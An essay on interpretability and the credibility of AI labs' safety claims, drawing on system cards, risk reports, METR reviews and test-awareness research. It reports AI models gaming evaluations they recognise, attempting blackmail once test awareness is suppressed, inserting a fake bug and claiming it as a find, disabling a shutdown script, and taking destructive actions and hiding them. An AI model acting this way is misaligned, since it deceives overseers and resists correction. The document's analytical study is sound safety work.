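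If these results carried over to AI, the phrase "global workspace" would affect readers more than any diagram of Claude's layers, mostly by making them feel they had understood. But the cases differ because Weisberg's team deliberately added irrelevant neuroscience, whereas Anthropic's researchers used global workspace theory to decide which experiments to run. The comparison with the theory could also put readers off, as it did on Slashdot.

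No published survey or experiment appears to have measured how news about interpretability changes what the public thinks of AI. Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by describing the spider experiment to several groups. Some descriptions would include the comparison to the brain and others would not, and the caveat about experience would come first, come last or be left out. Researchers could then ask each group whether Claude has feelings and whether its makers can tell when it is lying. The answers would show whether Huxiu's writer is right that the caveat hardly changes what readers believe.

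## Do these findings make the labs' safety claims more believable?

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests it in staged situations and reports in the system card how often it misbehaved. If the model can tell that a situation is staged, its good behaviour is much weaker evidence of safety. Anthropic therefore also examines activations to find out what the model recognised but did not mention.

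### Three system cards

Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests in 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that this score was misleading because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for test awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0 to about 8 per cent. The true rate could be higher, because this only partly corrected for test awareness, or lower, because such steering can disturb a model in unrelated ways.

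In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 in alignment tests and slightly worse than Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware these actions were "transgressive" as it took them, which makes them harder to excuse as mistakes.

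Mythos 5 also often recognised that it was being tested or graded, and did not always mention this. In its summary of the Fable 5 system card, the firm Digital Applied (2026) reports that about 24 per cent of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of gaming the grader contained hidden awareness of being graded. This awareness affected how the model presented its work, such as whether it added hedges, but not the code itself. The card for the earlier Mythos Preview already had sections on measuring and suppressing unspoken test awareness, as Anthropic had done with Sonnet 4.5.

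Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic kept its estimate of the risk from misalignment at "low". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed, but complained that such ratings are "ultimately a function of vibes". He says Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides whether the new model has crossed a threshold, and that this usually works well.

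| Model | Safety conclusion | Evidence from inside the model | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | No misaligned behaviour in existing tests | The rate rose to about 8% after researchers suppressed test awareness | Its behaviour in similar tests, and whether the method works on open-weight models |
| Mythos 5 | About as well behaved as Opus 4.8 | It seemed to know that some destructive actions were transgressive | Whether it takes such actions, but not whether it knows |
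| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Misalignment risk is "low" | A section of internal ("white-box") tests | Its behaviour and abilities, which the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation group METR also examined |

For Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5, the internal evidence made the model look worse than its behaviour did. That makes the evidence more believable, since a company has little reason to invent evidence against its own product. If the same tools had found no problems, the result would deserve less trust, because outsiders have no way to tell whether the model had no problems or the tools missed them.

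### Incident investigations

Whether a model knows it is being tested matters less when it does real damage. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems that year, and tried to cover up actions their instructions ruled out. Anthropic published investigations of several cybersecurity incidents and of one during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. A third report, dated 9 October on Anthropic's *Alignment* page, covers unintended actions in evaluations and in the company's internal use of Claude. Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

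Internal evidence can add to what a transcript shows, as it did in one of Anthropic's pre-release audits. Opus 4.6 was asked to find a bug in the kernel, the core of an operating system. It failed, then decided to insert a fake bug and present it as a discovery. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that "panic" appeared in the Jacobian lens at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" appeared before it had written any word related to deception. A reader of the transcript could see the fake bug, but the lens gave extra evidence that the model recognised it as fake while deciding to add it.

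In the other audit, Opus 4.5 searched the web for recent interpretability research. The auditor returned fake results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and released unsafe models. Opus ignored them and reported made-up progress instead. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model read the results, which suggests that it took them for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through planted text. Neel Nanda wrote in the invited commentary that he would not have thought of this explanation on first reading. He did not take the Opus 4.6 examples as strong evidence of practical use, again because he expected false positives.

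The incidents also led Anthropic to raise its official estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from the "very low" that earlier assessments had supported to "low" in the September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Its confidence therefore fell because of events that were outside the laboratory's control and that other people could partly observe.

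Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August shows where internal evidence fits into the larger argument. One of its main claims is that severe misalignment across many situations, of a kind nobody has noticed, is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this with four weaker claims, based on:

- its experience with earlier models
- experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly
- the training that these particular models received
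- its alignment assessment

Interpretability can strengthen the alignment assessment more directly than the other parts, because that assessment depends on whether the tests measured the model's normal behaviour. Anthropic lists as one limitation that its models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

### The blackmail test

The staged test in which Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive shows how much this possibility can matter. Gurnee and colleagues used six versions of the prompt and searched the lens's top 20 words for ones that clearly marked the scenario as artificial, such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". They ran each version 30 times with the directions for these words intact and 30 times with them removed from the workspace layers at every token.

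| | Normal model | After removing the directions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude writes that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Claude attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs (7%) |

If the removal had made no difference and the runs were independent, there would be about a 1 in 10,000 chance of all 13 attempts falling in the altered group. Claude still refused in most of the altered runs, usually because it considered blackmail wrong whatever its own situation, so its good behaviour did not depend only on recognising the test.

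The normal model made 0 attempts in 180 runs, which would have looked very reassuring in a system card. By the usual statistics, that result suggests a true rate below about 1.7 per cent, but the altered model's rate was four times that. Running the normal test thousands more times would not have revealed the higher rate, because Claude could have recognised the scenario every time.

Nanda accepted that words about blackmail and fakery appeared in the lens, but called the effect of removing them "confounded". Claude reasons in writing before it acts. Removing the direction for "fake" makes it less likely to write that word, and reasoning that never mentions a test may lead to a different decision. Censoring Claude's written reasoning could therefore explain the extra blackmail, even if it had no hidden belief about the test. Nanda suggested that deleting the words from Claude's vocabulary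 might also have made it mention tests much less.

He still expected some real effect, because the normal model never attempted blackmail even in runs where it did not mention a test. The published numbers allow a rough check. Claude did not mention a test in 29 per cent of the normal runs, or about 52 of them. If silence alone raised the rate of blackmail to 7 per cent, those runs should have contained about four attempts, and the chance of none would be about 2 per cent. This counts against the simplest version of the objection but doesn't settle the matter, because a run in which Claude happens not to mention a test may differ from one in which it cannot. Anthropic could learn more by blocking mentions of a test in Claude's output while leaving its activations unchanged.

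The removal may also have missed some of Claude's test awareness. The forum post *No Space Like J Space* suggests that a model might have an "automatic" awareness outside the workspace, a vague sense that a situation resembles an evaluation. If this also restrained Claude, 7 per cent would be an underestimate.

The objection affects the claim about hidden representations much more than the claim about safety tests. If Nanda's simpler explanation is right, Claude behaved better because it could write "this is a test". If Gurnee's team is right, silently recognizing the test also contributed. Either way, the score of 0 in 180 depended on Claude treating the scenario as a test, so it is poor evidence of how Claude would behave in a real office.

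### Is behaviour better evidence than activations?

Outsiders can judge behavioural tests much more easily than interpretability findings. Anyone with access to a model can repeat a prompt and count the results, without trusting a lab's choice of layer, direction or label. Behaviour alone can also sometimes explain a worrying result.

Google DeepMind's team describes such a case. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems at a computer terminal and had been told that the machine would shut down before all the problems were done. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after the researchers had written "please let us shut you down". They planned to try the easiest methods first, so they read the model's written reasoning, which showed that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini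 always complied, and they never needed to look at its activations.

Dario Amodei argued against relying on behaviour in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that looking for deceit by talking to a model is a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may reveal something, but they are obviously unreliable.

An invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model would behave dangerously in real use, and that a safe model always passes the lab's tests. If a dangerous model passes with probability *m*, then:

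P(dangerous | passed) = 0.1*m* / (0.1*m* + 0.9)

If *m* is 0.3, a pass lowers the reader's estimate from 10 to about 3 per cent. If the model recognises most tests and *m* is 0.9, the estimate falls only to 9 per cent. If the lab then adds an internal check that flags half of the dangerous models that pass the test and a fifth of the safe ones, passing both lowers the estimate to 6 per cent. But if the check actually flags only a fifth of the dangerous models too, passing it is no evidence of safety, and the estimate stays at 9 per cent.

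The value of a clean scan therefore depends on how often the tool catches real problems. Researchers can estimate this by testing the tool on a model with a known fault. Gurnee's team used a model that other Anthropic researchers had trained to please reward models, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 even on unrelated questions, such as multiplying 17 by 23. They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim, and the logit lens found neither word at the same positions. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew which words to look for. An accidental fault may also leave fainter traces than a deliberately trained one.

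Outsiders used to be able to read a model's written reasoning in many cases, and it revealed more than the final answer. Nanda explains that a model can perform only a limited number of steps in one pass through its layers, so it has to write down intermediate results on hard problems. Larger models can do more in a single pass and need to write down less. He does not expect monitoring of written reasoning to work forever.

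The latest models fit this prediction. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

*Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* tested whether versions of Nemotron and Qwen3.5 could respond to signs of an evaluation without mentioning it. The researchers trained the models to add type hints, small labels in Python code, more often when a task looked like an evaluation. They then resampled the written reasoning until no detectable mention of an evaluation remained. The models still added type hints more often on test-like tasks than on ordinary ones, with a gap of 7.0 per cent in Nemotron and 65.3 per cent in the smaller Qwen model. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded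 that the model had not noticed the test.

Simple probes could still detect the difference. The researchers trained them on tasks unrelated to coding, then applied them to the coding answers. Given one answer from each setting, a probe would rank the pair correctly 81 per cent of the time in Nemotron and 71 per cent in Qwen, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The probes are far too unreliable to rule out silent test awareness in a particular model, though a lab could use them to detect a problem with a set of tests. The study shows that a model's actions, written reasoning and activations can be inconsistent with one another, but it cannot show how common silent test awareness is, because the researchers trained the behaviour into the models.

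Some interpretability tools turn activations into readable sentences. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* points out that the part of the tool that writes the sentences can describe thoughts that the model under study never had. An outsider who reads such a sentence in a system card can't compare it with the activations behind it.

### What METR said about the risk reports

Labs can give selected outsiders more access than the public has. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with such access. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version left out. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment.

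In early 2026, METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report for Opus 4.6, one dated 11 February and a revised one that Anthropic sent on 3 March. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, but that more analysis would improve some parts.

METR was much more critical in May. Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Claude model automating research and development in any field was very low. METR's reviewers wrote in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that they "do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". They kept this verdict in an updated review that accounted for changes METR (2026) expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

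The criticism makes METR's earlier agreement more informative, because readers learn nothing from a reviewer that always approves. It also shows that Anthropic will share private material with a group that may publish an unfavourable verdict. But the May review concerned what Claude could do, so its verdict isn't direct evidence about whether Anthropic interprets Claude's activations correctly. A reviewer can use unredacted documents to check an argument and the numbers missing from the public version, but would have to run a steering experiment on the model to check it.

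This kind of review is also not automatic. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust, which can elect most of Anthropic's board, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. He advised it to request one next time.

### The goal for 2027

Outsiders can measure Anthropic against Amodei's essay, which said the company's goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet that within five to ten years interpretability would become an "MRI for AI", a scan that could reliably diagnose faults such as a tendency to lie or seek power. He expected such scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tests its most capable models before release.

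As of December 2026, the goal of reliably detecting most problems looks out of reach unless the next year brings a large advance. Anthropic's tools do detect some problems, and the company uses them in its system cards and investigations, as Amodei hoped. But the doubts that Gurnee's team and Nanda expressed about relying on the lens are hard to reconcile with meeting that goal. The bet on an "MRI" runs until at least 2030, so it is too early to judge.

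Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already given up a similar goal. Nanda said in 2025 that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out" (*Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*). He saw no realistic way to give the strong guarantees that some people wanted. On 1 December that year, his team announced that it had shifted from reverse-engineering whole networks to practical safety problems. Nanda and colleagues now start with a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that stands in for a problem they expect with future ones. They try the simplest methods first, including some that don't use the model's internals.

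The team's main example of what went wrong was its own work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024 they had measured progress by how accurately and sparsely an autoencoder could reconstruct activations. Six months after Anthropic's first article on the method, they felt they had learned little about whether it could do what they wanted. They learned much more when they tried the method on practical tasks, where it often lost to simple probes. Autoencoders also did no better than ordinary steering in the Sonnet 4.5 audit. The team still wanted part of the field to continue ambitious research.

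Anthropic announced on 3 December 2026 that its interpretability team had also changed direction. The team had mainly tried to explain networks completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey writes that over the past year it has moved towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring for misalignment that is not expressed in a model's words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey attributes the change mostly to need, because more of models' reasoning is hidden and real incidents require investigation. DeepMind's team had given similar reasons but also described where its earlier approach had failed.

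### Do changes of strategy cost credibility?

Some readers of DeepMind's announcement thought it reflected badly on the field. A commenter who had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah, but thanked Nanda for being open about it, since "most people pivot quietly". Another commenter objected to the new strategy, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have named the practical benefits of their theories in advance, and that researchers who must show results soon will avoid the work that leads to breakthroughs. DeepMind's team conceded that this might be true but thought too many researchers already followed their curiosity.

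*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises a problem that matters more for safety claims. If labs keep whichever method scores best on a task, they may end up with methods that are good at changing a model's behaviour but don't explain it. Steering against test awareness may be an example. It made the tests of Sonnet 4.5 more informative, but a lab can use it without knowing how the model recognises a test.

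The changes should lower a reader's confidence in the labs' forecasts. Amodei wrote in 2025 that recent advances had put the field "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way", and within two years his company's team had moved its main effort elsewhere. But the changes should also raise confidence in the researchers' reports of their own results, especially at DeepMind, whose team published evidence against a method it had spent much of a year on.

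As labs turn to practical work, outsiders can also verify less of what they publish. An account of what Claude was "thinking" during an incident concerns one model on one occasion, so even a successful replication on an open-weight model would provide little evidence about whether the account is right.
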